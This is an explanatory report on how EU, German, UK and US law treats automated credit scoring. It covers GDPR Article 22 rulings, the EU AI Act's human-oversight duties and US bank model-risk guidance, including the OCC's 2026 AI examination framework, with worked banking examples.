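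The lender whose staff weigh the whole file refuses 60% of low-scoring applicants. Neither its decisions nor the bureau's scores are likely to fall under Article 22.

These percentages are inconclusive evidence. If the underwriters who review refusals approved only 3 of the 300, they might be accepting the score without reading the files, or the files might support the score. To find out which, the bank would need records of what the underwriters examined, or planted files with known errors.

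### What applicants must be told

Another case concerned what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

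The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it applied to the customer's data, but it does not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be a clear explanation. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

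The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank with a cutoff of 640 could tell an applicant who scored 634 that she would have scored 643 without the €2,000 debt on her file. If she had already repaid that debt, she would know what to challenge. A letter that only mentioned "insufficient creditworthiness" would not help her find the mistake.

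Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated credit card refusals properly, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had refused cards to several customers with good credit records, who then asked for the reasons. The fine did not penalise the automation itself. The authority reduced it substantially because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it. The Berlin authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over an automated card refusal, also for a lack of transparency (IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*).

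### Germany's new scoring law

Germany has now created a clearer legal basis for scoring. Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026 and authorises companies to produce and use scores as an exception to Article 22. The text in the federal law gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), bars these scores from using:

- sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity
- age, sex or name
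- data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses.

A company that produces scores must disclose, on request, the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is and who received it. It must keep this information for a year. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide.

The Deutscher Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) estimates that companies will receive about 20,000 such challenges a year. It allows 15 minutes for each at €34 an hour, or €8.50 per case. That time has to cover finding the data and writing a reply, which would leave little time to reconsider the evidence.

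The governing CDU/CSU argued that the law gives banks more certainty. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for digital businesses, said the draft failed to do so and criticised its complete ban on address data. The opposition AfD predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of banned data to get better terms, since consent remains a separate exception to Article 22.

The same German legislation implements an EU directive on consumer credit. If a credit check for a consumer loan other than a mortgage includes any automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a person to explain and review the check. This right applies even if an employee already took part in the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

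### Proposed EU changes and the UK's test

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help a bank that employs underwriters, because under the current wording a customer can argue that the bank had no need to automate.

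EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a ban with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also criticises the Commission for abandoning the general ban. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing article applies until the two agree.

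The United Kingdom has already changed its version of the GDPR. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes credit scoring. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

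The UK has also relaxed the ban itself. A lender can make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the EU's exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The lender must tell customers about these decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene. The hypothetical lender that always follows the score could therefore keep its system in the UK if it offered these safeguards. The Schufa ruling does not bind UK courts, which can decide whether a bureau's score counts as a decision.

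### Should the law depend on human involvement?

A reviewer can use facts that the model lacks, and the customer can dispute the decision with a person. A regulator can ask who made a decision and on what evidence, without having to work out whether a complex model is accurate.

The main objection is that the rule rewards lenders for adding token reviewers. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" has long been a concern for this reason. Suppose a bank has 10,000 refusals to review and pays staff €34 an hour. If staff spend two minutes confirming each one, the work costs about €11,300. A 12-minute review of the documents would cost €68,000. If nobody checks how the bank reviews cases, the cheaper process may appear to take its decisions outside Article 22. Customers could then lose their rights to an explanation and a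 genuine review, without benefiting from the two-minute check.

The authorities' test is meant to prevent this, but the bank holds most of the evidence about what its reviewers did. The Schufa ruling helps when the bank buys a score, because the bureau may still have to comply with Article 22. The ruling does not settle whether a score from a bank's own model also counts as a decision. A court might treat it as one, but the CJEU was concerned about missing explanations because the bureau and the bank were separate companies, and a bank with its own model has all the information itself.

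Another objection is that human involvement is a poor measure of quality. Article 22 restricts an accurate, well-tested model but not a biased underwriter. In the JRC's experiment, bank staff chose no better with an AI's advice than without it.

A law could instead give everyone seriously affected by a credit decision the right to an explanation and a review, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Germany's new rule for consumer loans comes close to this and removes much of the incentive to add token human reviewers, but it helps only borrowers who ask. In its estimate for challenges to credit scores, the Bundestag committee assumed that only one in 20 people with an unfavourable result would contest it.

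## The EU AI Act's oversight duties for credit scoring

While Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took part in a decision, the EU's 2024 AI Act covers what that person must know and be able to do. From 2 December 2027, it will require banks to assign oversight of credit-scoring AI to trained staff with the power to overrule the model. It does not specify what share of the model's errors those staff must catch.

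### Which bank systems are high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except AI for detecting financial fraud. According to a recital, or explanatory note, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this is because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and scoring may perpetuate past discrimination.

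The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A model that learned its weights from past loans fits this definition, but a scorecard whose points staff chose by hand does not. Point 5(b) covers only natural persons, so it leaves out models that score companies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. The table shows examples from *Essential Services*, the Commission's guidance page on the Act.

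| Purpose of the system | High-risk under point 5(b)? |
|---|---|
| Scoring applicants for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Producing credit bureau scores for other companies | Yes |
| Watching existing loans for early signs of default | No, if only for internal prudential purposes |
| Valuing collateral | No, if it assesses only the asset |
| Deciding on loans against a customer's securities | No |
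| Helping applicants complete the form | No, if it plays no part in the assessment |

The last exclusion applies even if the tool shows applicants how particular answers might affect their chances. Loan officers at the German bank used similar feedback to get applicants past the cutoff.

William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any of its functions is high-risk. Systems that detect money laundering are ordinarily not high-risk, unless the bank also uses them for credit scoring.

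Because of the exception for fraud detection, the Act's oversight duties apply to credit scoring but not to fraud models. Yet a fraud model that wrongly flags an honest applicant can lead a bank to refuse that person an account or a loan, just as a low credit score can.

### Providers and deployers

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, and a bank can be both a provider and a deployer.

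| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank uses a vendor's model under the vendor's name | Vendor | Bank |
| Bank builds and uses its own model | Bank | Bank |
| Bank puts its own name on a vendor's model | Bank | Bank |
| Bank substantially modifies a vendor's model | Bank | Bank |
| Bank adapts a general-purpose language model to assess borrowers | Bank | Bank |
| Bureau runs its own model and sells the scores | Bureau | Bureau |

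A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance. Lowering the cutoff from 640 to 620 would probably not qualify, because it changes the bank's lending policy but not the model.

If a bank becomes the provider of a vendor's system, the vendor must give the bank the technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide access for testing. A vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that adapts a language model for lending should therefore check the vendor's terms first.

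A bank that only buys scores may not be a deployer of the bureau's model. In that case, the bureau must arrange oversight of the model, while the bank remains responsible for any of its own AI that uses the scores.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the bank to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

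1. **Understand and monitor the system.** An underwriter should know if the model learned mainly from salaried workers, and should notice if the share of applicants in the review band suddenly doubles.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** The provider might warn underwriters that they could accept "recommended decline" without opening the payslips. The article requires awareness, which does not guarantee that they will open them.
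3. **Interpret the output correctly.** A score of 634 is a ranking, not a 63.4% chance of repayment.
4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output.** At the German bank, officers could not override the cutoff. Under Article 14, whoever oversaw such a system would need a way to do so.
5. **Stop the system safely.** If a scoring model fails, the bank could send new applications to underwriters. With 1,000 applications a day and 40 files per underwriter, this would take 25 people. A bank with six underwriters would add 760 files to its backlog every day.

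Article 14 does not require a person to approve each loan. A bank could meet the article's requirements with a human-on-the-loop arrangement, but would still have to comply with the GDPR.

Giving staff more information about a model can help them manipulate it. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. One bank had a model that marked mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. The bank told the employees who used the model little about how it worked, so that they could not game it.

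If those employees were also the overseers, they would probably know too little to meet Article 14. The bank could separate the jobs. The person who enters an applicant's income would see only the colour, and an underwriter who cannot change the figures would see the reasons.

### What Article 26 requires of the bank

As a deployer, the bank must follow the provider's instructions and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This is stricter than the Act's general duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the EU weakened in 2026 by removing the requirement for a sufficient level of knowledge.

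A bank needs evidence that its overseers can act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2* warns that an organisation chart is not enough evidence. It suggests recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where they escalate problems and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

The bank must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty would cover a bank that used a model designed for office workers to score self-employed builders. It applies less clearly to a loan officer who understates one customer's debts, because the data field is relevant and only the figure is false.

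Finally, the bank has to monitor the system. If the bank has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use of the system.

### Records and explanations

| Record | Who produces it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Design, data, test results and oversight measures |
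| Instructions for use | Provider | Purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to oversee the system |
| Logs | The system | Events while the system is running |
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | Deployer | Who could be harmed, how, and what the bank will do about it |
| Notice and explanation | Deployer | That the bank uses AI, and its role in the decision |

The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years. The bank must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for checking a credit model, whose forecasts can take two years to test. Automatic logs may also leave out the underwriter's reason for an override, so the bank needs to record that separately.

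Most private companies do not have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, but the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 27* includes any deployer of credit-scoring AI. Before first use, the bank must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people it may affect
- the specific risks to them
- how people will oversee it
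- what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints.

The bank sends the results to the authority. It can refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating the same material.

The bank must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. If a decision based on the system's output seriously affects them and they believe it harms their rights, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when an underwriter made a genuine decision with the model's help.

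### Where banking rules are enough

Banks already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance, and complying with those rules fulfils some of their duties under the Act. A bank that complies satisfies the general duty to monitor a high-risk system. It can keep logs and technical documentation with its other banking records.

A bank that builds its own model can also use its existing governance to meet most of the Act's quality-management requirements, but not those for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. A software vendor that is not a regulated financial institution cannot do this, even if all its customers are banks.

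The Act has no such shortcut for Article 14 or for the duty to choose competent overseers. A bank's existing validation team may help it meet these duties, but the bank must still show that someone can understand and overrule the model while it is in use.

In 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common standards for bank supervision, compared the Act with banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the EBA told the Commission how existing law already addresses the Act's key requirements. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines of its own.

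The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that banks were listing their AI systems and assessing their own compliance, but it saw only a few that had effectively adapted their data standards to AI models. Suitable rules on paper may therefore be poor evidence about the data a model uses.

National financial supervisors will generally enforce the Act for banks' credit models. A bank or vendor that breaches its main duties under the Act could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

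### Dates and missing standards

The duties for credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before the original start date.

The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an approved "harmonised" standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the provider has to work out for itself what effective oversight means and defend its answer. The regulation sets no completion date for the standards. The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

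The Article 86 right to an explanation is in a chapter that the EU did not postpone. However, the rule that makes credit scoring high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 before then.

The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system on the market or in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells one copy of a model in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model to other banks in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline. This exemption gives banks a reason to launch models early and avoid redesigning them, even if a new design would be fairer.

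### A bank with a vendor's model

Suppose a bank licenses a credit model that a vendor first launches in January 2028. Before selling it, the vendor must test it, prepare the technical documentation and instructions, and assess whether it complies with the Act. For credit scoring, the vendor does this assessment itself, without an outside body.

The instructions say that the model is for unsecured loans of up to €50,000 and that it is less accurate for self-employed people. The bank assesses the risks to applicants and gives underwriters the power to overrule the model. It decides that an underwriter will review every self-employed applicant whose score is below the cutoff.

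Suppose a bank uses a vendor's credit-scoring model and refuses credit to a self-employed designer. If she asks for an explanation, the bank owes her one, even though the vendor built the model. The bank cannot explain the refusal clearly unless the vendor supplies usable reasons, so it needs to agree with the vendor on what those reasons will include before signing the contract.

In June, staff notice that self-employed applicants' scores have fallen by 30 points. Responsibility depends on the cause:

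- If the vendor's latest update misreads business income, the vendor must correct the model. The bank must report the problem and suspend the model if it may endanger applicants' rights.
- If the bank's own software sends monthly income to a field for annual income, the bank must fix its input data.
- If underwriters saw the fall in scores but had no power to act, the bank has failed to arrange proper oversight.

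In September, the bank wants to retrain the model on its own customers' data. If the vendor planned and assessed this kind of retraining, it remains the provider. Otherwise, the bank may become the provider and have to assess the new version itself.

The bank may also want to check whether the model treats ethnic groups differently. Since July 2026, the Act has allowed deployers to use sensitive personal data for this when it is strictly necessary and other data would not work. The bank must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. Using this data could give a more reliable answer than estimates of race like Upstart's, but the bank would still need to obtain it.

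### Oversight without a measure of success

In this example, the bank could meet every formal requirement even if its underwriters missed most of the model's errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes Walter's complaint that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The JRC's experiment with bank staff gives his view some support.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for relying on providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank sets the time targets that may lead staff to ignore it. Awareness is also hard to enforce, because an authority can check whether an underwriter attended training but cannot easily check whether the underwriter had automation bias in mind when refusing a particular loan.

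Defenders of the Act can point out that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", so an authority could ask for evidence that they do. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, and uses oversight partly to address the remaining risks. Future standards could give more detail on how to test oversight, and *Automation bias in the AI Act* proposes that they refer to current research on the bias.

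A single pass mark would also be hard to set, because reviewers have to catch a larger share of errors to improve an accurate model than to improve a poor one. Requiring them to catch 50% of errors could be strict enough for one model and too lenient for another.

However, the law could require banks to measure and report how many errors their reviewers catch and how many correct answers they wrongly change, without setting a minimum standard. Estimating both rates would require about 850 test files. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them would take 170 hours, or just over four weeks of one underwriter's time.

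## United States guidance from 2011 to the OCC framework of 2026

US bank supervisors rely mainly on guidance, which describes good practice but is not legally binding, whereas the EU AI Act gives banks legal duties backed by fines. In April 2026, the US supervisors replaced their main guidance on models with a shorter, less prescriptive version. In November, the OCC added a framework to help its bank examiners review newer kinds of AI.

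### What supervisors asked for in 2011

The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the original guidance in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into numerical estimates, including methods whose inputs were opinions.

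The agencies asked banks to list their models, have independent staff test them, and document them well enough for a newcomer to understand how the models worked. Banks were to review every model at least once a year. Boards and senior managers were responsible for establishing these practices.

In the 2011 guidance, the agencies also expected banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. They saw frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model needed revision. They also warned that users tend to challenge only the parts of a model that affect their own results or pay. The German loan officers, for instance, had good reason to complain about a strict cutoff but no reason to complain about a lenient one.

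The OCC had begun to relax its approach before 2026. In 2025 it clarified that its guidance did not require community banks, which are mostly small and local, to validate their models every year.

### A narrower definition of a model

When the agencies issued the April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, its examiners' handbook on model risk and the 2021 statement on money-laundering models.

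The new guidance applies only to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. JPMorgan's 2012 risk model ran on spreadsheets but would still be covered, because it used statistics to estimate losses. The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI, but machine-learning models that only return a score are covered.

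The table applies these definitions to some invented systems at a large national bank.

| System | Most relevant document |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's debts | Neither |
| Fixed rule that flags cash deposits above $10,000 | Probably neither |
| Machine-learning credit score | April guidance |
| Language model that drafts refusal letters | OCC's November framework |
| AI agent that pays out approved loans | OCC's November framework |

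A validator can still have reason to check an excluded spreadsheet. If the credit model takes an applicant's total debts from the spreadsheet, a mistake in the sum will change the score. The Federal Reserve counts the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk.

### Materiality and validation

Under the April guidance, a bank decides how closely to check a model mainly by its materiality. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business it affects. A model that decides loan applications is more material than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more material.

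A model's materiality can grow quickly. Suppose a bank tries a new credit model on 50 loans of $12,000 each, or $600,000 in total. If it then uses the model for 5,000 such loans, the exposure is $60 million. The bank should decide before the trial how many loans would trigger a full review, because staff may be reluctant to interrupt a successful launch.

Banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If the models for credit cards, car loans and overdrafts all use the same credit bureau's figure for existing debt, one error in that figure could affect all three, yet validators reviewing each model separately might describe the risk as modest.

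Effective challenge has changed little since 2011, but the agencies no longer suggest an annual review of every model. Each bank decides when to review a model based on its purpose, how often it changes and what data is available.

The Federal Reserve considers comparison with real outcomes a useful test of expert judgement when a model's design relies heavily on it. Earnest's staff allegedly chose variables because they expected them to predict default, and this comparison would have shown whether the variables did.

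Banks also choose how far actual results may differ from a model's forecasts before they investigate. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% default rate, and the bank investigates whenever the actual rate differs from the forecast by more than one percentage point. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about 30% of the time with 500 loans, but almost never with 5,000. A bank that uses the same threshold for both groups would waste effort on the smaller one, or get used to ignoring its warnings.

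### Overlays and feedback from users

Unlike an override, an overlay typically adjusts a model's output for a whole group of cases. The April guidance lists overlays as one possible response when a model no longer performs as expected.

Suppose a large employer closes, and the invented bank expects local borrowers to default 1.5 times as often as its model predicts. The bank multiplies their predicted default rates by 1.5. It breaks even at a default rate of 10%, so it now refuses local applicants whose original predicted rate was above about 6.7%.

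The bank must also know when to remove the overlay. If developers retrain the model on loans made after the closure, its predictions may already include the higher risk. The model would then predict 9% for a customer whose true risk is 9%, and the old overlay would raise that to 13.5%. The bank would refuse the loan and give up an expected profit of $60. Recording the overlay's reason and end date would help developers avoid counting the same risk twice.

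The agencies also encourage banks to collect feedback from model users. For example, underwriters may notice that a model gives low scores to people who have just moved for a better job. Developers can then test whether these people default more often than others with similar incomes. The April guidance omits the 2011 warning about users' self-interest, but the warning is still sound, so developers should test complaints before acting on them.

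The April guidance, the main document on conventional credit models for US banks, does not mention overrides. A bank could treat them as user feedback or include them in its monitoring, but the agencies no longer advise it to track the reasons for overrides and their results. The FDIC's examiners' manual still covers overrides in credit scoring.

### Inventories, documentation and vendors

In 2011 the agencies listed details that a model inventory should contain, such as each model's uses, restrictions, inputs, validation dates and responsible staff. They now describe keeping an inventory as common practice and suggest including enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together.

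The advice on documentation is just as brief. Good documentation helps a bank keep operating when staff leave and track recommendations, responses and exceptions. If a validator asks for a new test on recession loans, the file should show who agreed to run it and what they found. Without that record, the next validator may have to rediscover the problem.

A bank that buys a model should compare the model's results with what happens to the bank's own customers. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes. A vendor's test on borrowers across the country is weak evidence of how a changed version will perform in one city.

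### The limits on the guidance and the footnotes

The agencies expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They generally exclude smaller banks unless those banks have significant model risk, either because their models are widespread and complex or because their business goes beyond traditional community banking. The guidance could therefore still be relevant to a $5 billion bank that lends nationwide through an automated system.

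The agencies also state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. This is a smaller change than it seems, because rules from 2021 already barred them from criticising a bank merely for not following guidance. A footnote in the April document cites those rules and adds that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

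An examiner therefore could not criticise a bank simply for skipping a step in the guidance, but could act if the omission led the bank to take dangerous risks or if the model gave customers false reasons for refusals. However, evidence of harm may appear only after the bank has made thousands of loans.

Another footnote qualifies the exclusion of generative and agentic AI. A bank should still use its own risk-management practices to decide what controls these systems need. Stanley (2026) made a similar point in June in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, arguing that rapid progress may make definitive guidance impractical but that banks still have to deal with the risks.

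In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future". It would cover banks' use of AI in particular, including the generative and agentic systems that the guidance left out.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework supplements the April guidance and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC issued it alone, so it guides only OCC examiners.

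Following an executive order, the OCC uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and growing capabilities. Even a simple agent that follows fixed rules can be SI. Elsewhere, the term usually means AI far more capable than people.

The framework creates no duties for banks. They do not have to use it to assess their own systems, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. They would treat an AI system's bad loans as credit risk and its violations of consumer law as compliance risk.

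The framework may still influence banks in practice. Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding. Knowing what examiners may ask gives banks a reason to prepare answers.

The framework has 16 components, grouped into six pillars. The table shows how they might apply to a hypothetical tool that reads applicants' documents and drafts a lending recommendation.

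| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may draft a recommendation but not approve a loan |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | A misread payslip could lead to a refusal |
| Control | Ways to prevent harmful or unauthorised actions | An underwriter approves every decision |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named lending manager receives weekly error reports |
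| Resilience | How the bank contains and recovers from failures | Staff can switch to manual review |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | Auditors compare recommendations with the original files |

Human review is part of both control and oversight. The OCC uses the usual definitions of human-in-the-loop (approval before use) and human-on-the-loop (monitoring with the power to step in), according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

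The choice between monitoring and prior approval may depend on how much harm an error could do, whether staff can reverse it, how independently the system acts and how many cases it handles. If a system sorts applications into the wrong queue, staff can move them the next morning, so monitoring may be enough. If it sends $12,000 to a fraudster, the bank may never recover the money, so the case for prior approval is stronger.

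The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved the text.

### Risk tiers

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers based on the consequences of failure and how much control the bank hands over, not on how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

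Other factors may include how sensitive the data is, how easily staff can explain the output, and whether other systems depend on it. A bank can reassess a system after any material change. Suppose a language model drafts refusal letters and an underwriter checks each one. If the bank later lets the model send letters unchecked, mistakes will reach customers directly, even though the software is the same. The bank should therefore reconsider the risk tier before making this change.

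The OCC's tiers, like the rest of the framework, are voluntary. A bank could use its own, but an examiner might ask why it put two similar systems in different tiers.

### Documentation and audit

The OCC groups documentation, testing, vendor risk and internal audit under assurance. Examiners use them as evidence that a bank's controls still work, because a control that worked at launch may later fail unnoticed.

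Before launching an AI system, a bank may document the system's purpose, who may use it, what data it can access and what actions it can take. The document may also state what the system is not designed to do, and when a person must review its work or suspend the system. An inventory can link these limits to the system's owner and monitoring arrangements. The bank may also need rules for data from the system's use, such as staff instructions, outputs and logs.

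Auditors can then check whether staff followed the documents. If the policy requires a person to approve every loan, an auditor might take a random sample of loans and look for an approval dated before the payment. If 5% of the loans had no such approval, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time. With a sample of 60, that chance would fall to about 5%.

An underwriter can give approval without a real review, so the auditor would also need to know which documents the underwriter opened and how long the review took.

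### State examiners and questions for banks

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September 2026, their umbrella group published a guide to the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The guide covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026), which the federal agencies had left out in April. It may be especially useful to small banks, since most state-supervised banks are well below the $30 billion threshold.

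The 79% is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets. Most of the largest US banks have national charters, so the OCC's framework may affect far more lending even though it covers fewer banks.

Bankers were also discussing what federal examiners might ask after the April guidance. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests testing whether a bank could immediately name the person, rather than a committee, accountable for each AI agent in its critical business processes. Naming one person makes it clear who must act when an agent fails, but that person also needs the authority to stop the agent.

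### A file on one credit model

The invented bank with a cutoff of 640 could use the file below for its credit model. The last column gives examples of documents that mention each kind of record. "2011" and "2026" stand for the two versions of the model guidance, "OCC" for the November framework, "FDIC" for the examiners' manual, and "Earnest" for the Massachusetts settlement.

| Item | Entry | Mentioned in |
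|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Unsecured consumer loans up to $25,000, not business loans | 2011, 2026, OCC |
| People | Names of the owner, developer and validator | 2011, 2026, OCC |
| Importance | High, because the model scores 10,000 applicants a year | 2011, 2026, OCC |
| Data | Source and dates of past loans, known gaps | 2011, 2026, OCC, Earnest |
| Validation | Tests, findings and deadlines for fixes | 2011, 2026, OCC |
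| Monitoring | Default rates by score band, thresholds for action | 2011, 2026, OCC |
| Overlays | Size, reason, approver and end date | 2026 |
| User feedback | Underwriters' comments and developers' replies | 2011, 2026 |
| Outside data | The bureau's definitions and the bank's own checks | 2011, 2026, OCC |
| Overrides | Each departure from the recommendation and its reason | 2011, FDIC, Earnest |
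| Override results | Repayment by type of override and reason | 2011, Earnest |

The documents mention these subjects, but the exact entries are the bank's choice. Each override also needs its own record. For the customer with 634 points, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and score | Version 3, 634 points |
| Recommendation | Decline |
| Evidence the underwriter opened | Payslips, bureau report, hospital letter |
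| Decision | Approve $12,000 |
| Reason | Arrears caused by illness, payments on time since recovery |
| Authority | Named underwriter, may approve up to $15,000 |
| Time | Opened at 9:40, decided at 9:54 |
| Result | To be added after 12 and 24 months |

If the loan officer mistyped the customer's income, the underwriter should correct the figure and run the model again instead of recording an override. The file should keep both the original and corrected figures, which the German bank's official records did not do.

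The bank expects 500 overrides a year, 200 approvals and 300 refusals. At three minutes each, recording them would take 25 hours, a small amount of time for learning which reasons predict repayment. The file would also need the results of tests with planted errors to cover the errors that underwriters miss.

### Flexible guidance and its critics

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that one set of detailed rules would not suit every bank, since a bank with three simple models does not need the same paperwork as one with hundreds. The OCC (2026) presented the April guidance as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden. Its head, Jonathan Gould (2026), told senators that supervision should emphasise "examiner judgment, not arbitrary checklists".

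Detailed rules can also become outdated. A rule that requires staff to inspect every formula might suit a scorecard but would be of little use for a language model. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to check that AI systems operate safely.

However, examiners need longer to judge whether the tests in a validation report suit a particular model than to confirm that the report exists. In September, Gould limited the number of days examiners can spend at banks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*). Relying more on judgement while reducing the time for it could make examinations less thorough, unless examiners do more of the work off-site.

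The focus on financial risk could also lead examiners to overlook harm to customers. In August, the OCC and FDIC directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). The April guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences generally. Suppose a faulty model refuses loans to 200 customers who should have received them, each of whom would have earned the bank $600. The bank loses $120,000, which is immaterial if it has $50 billion in assets. An examiner who looks only for large losses could miss the fault, although consumer law may still protect the customers.

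Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and escalate those criticisms. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI-related risks.

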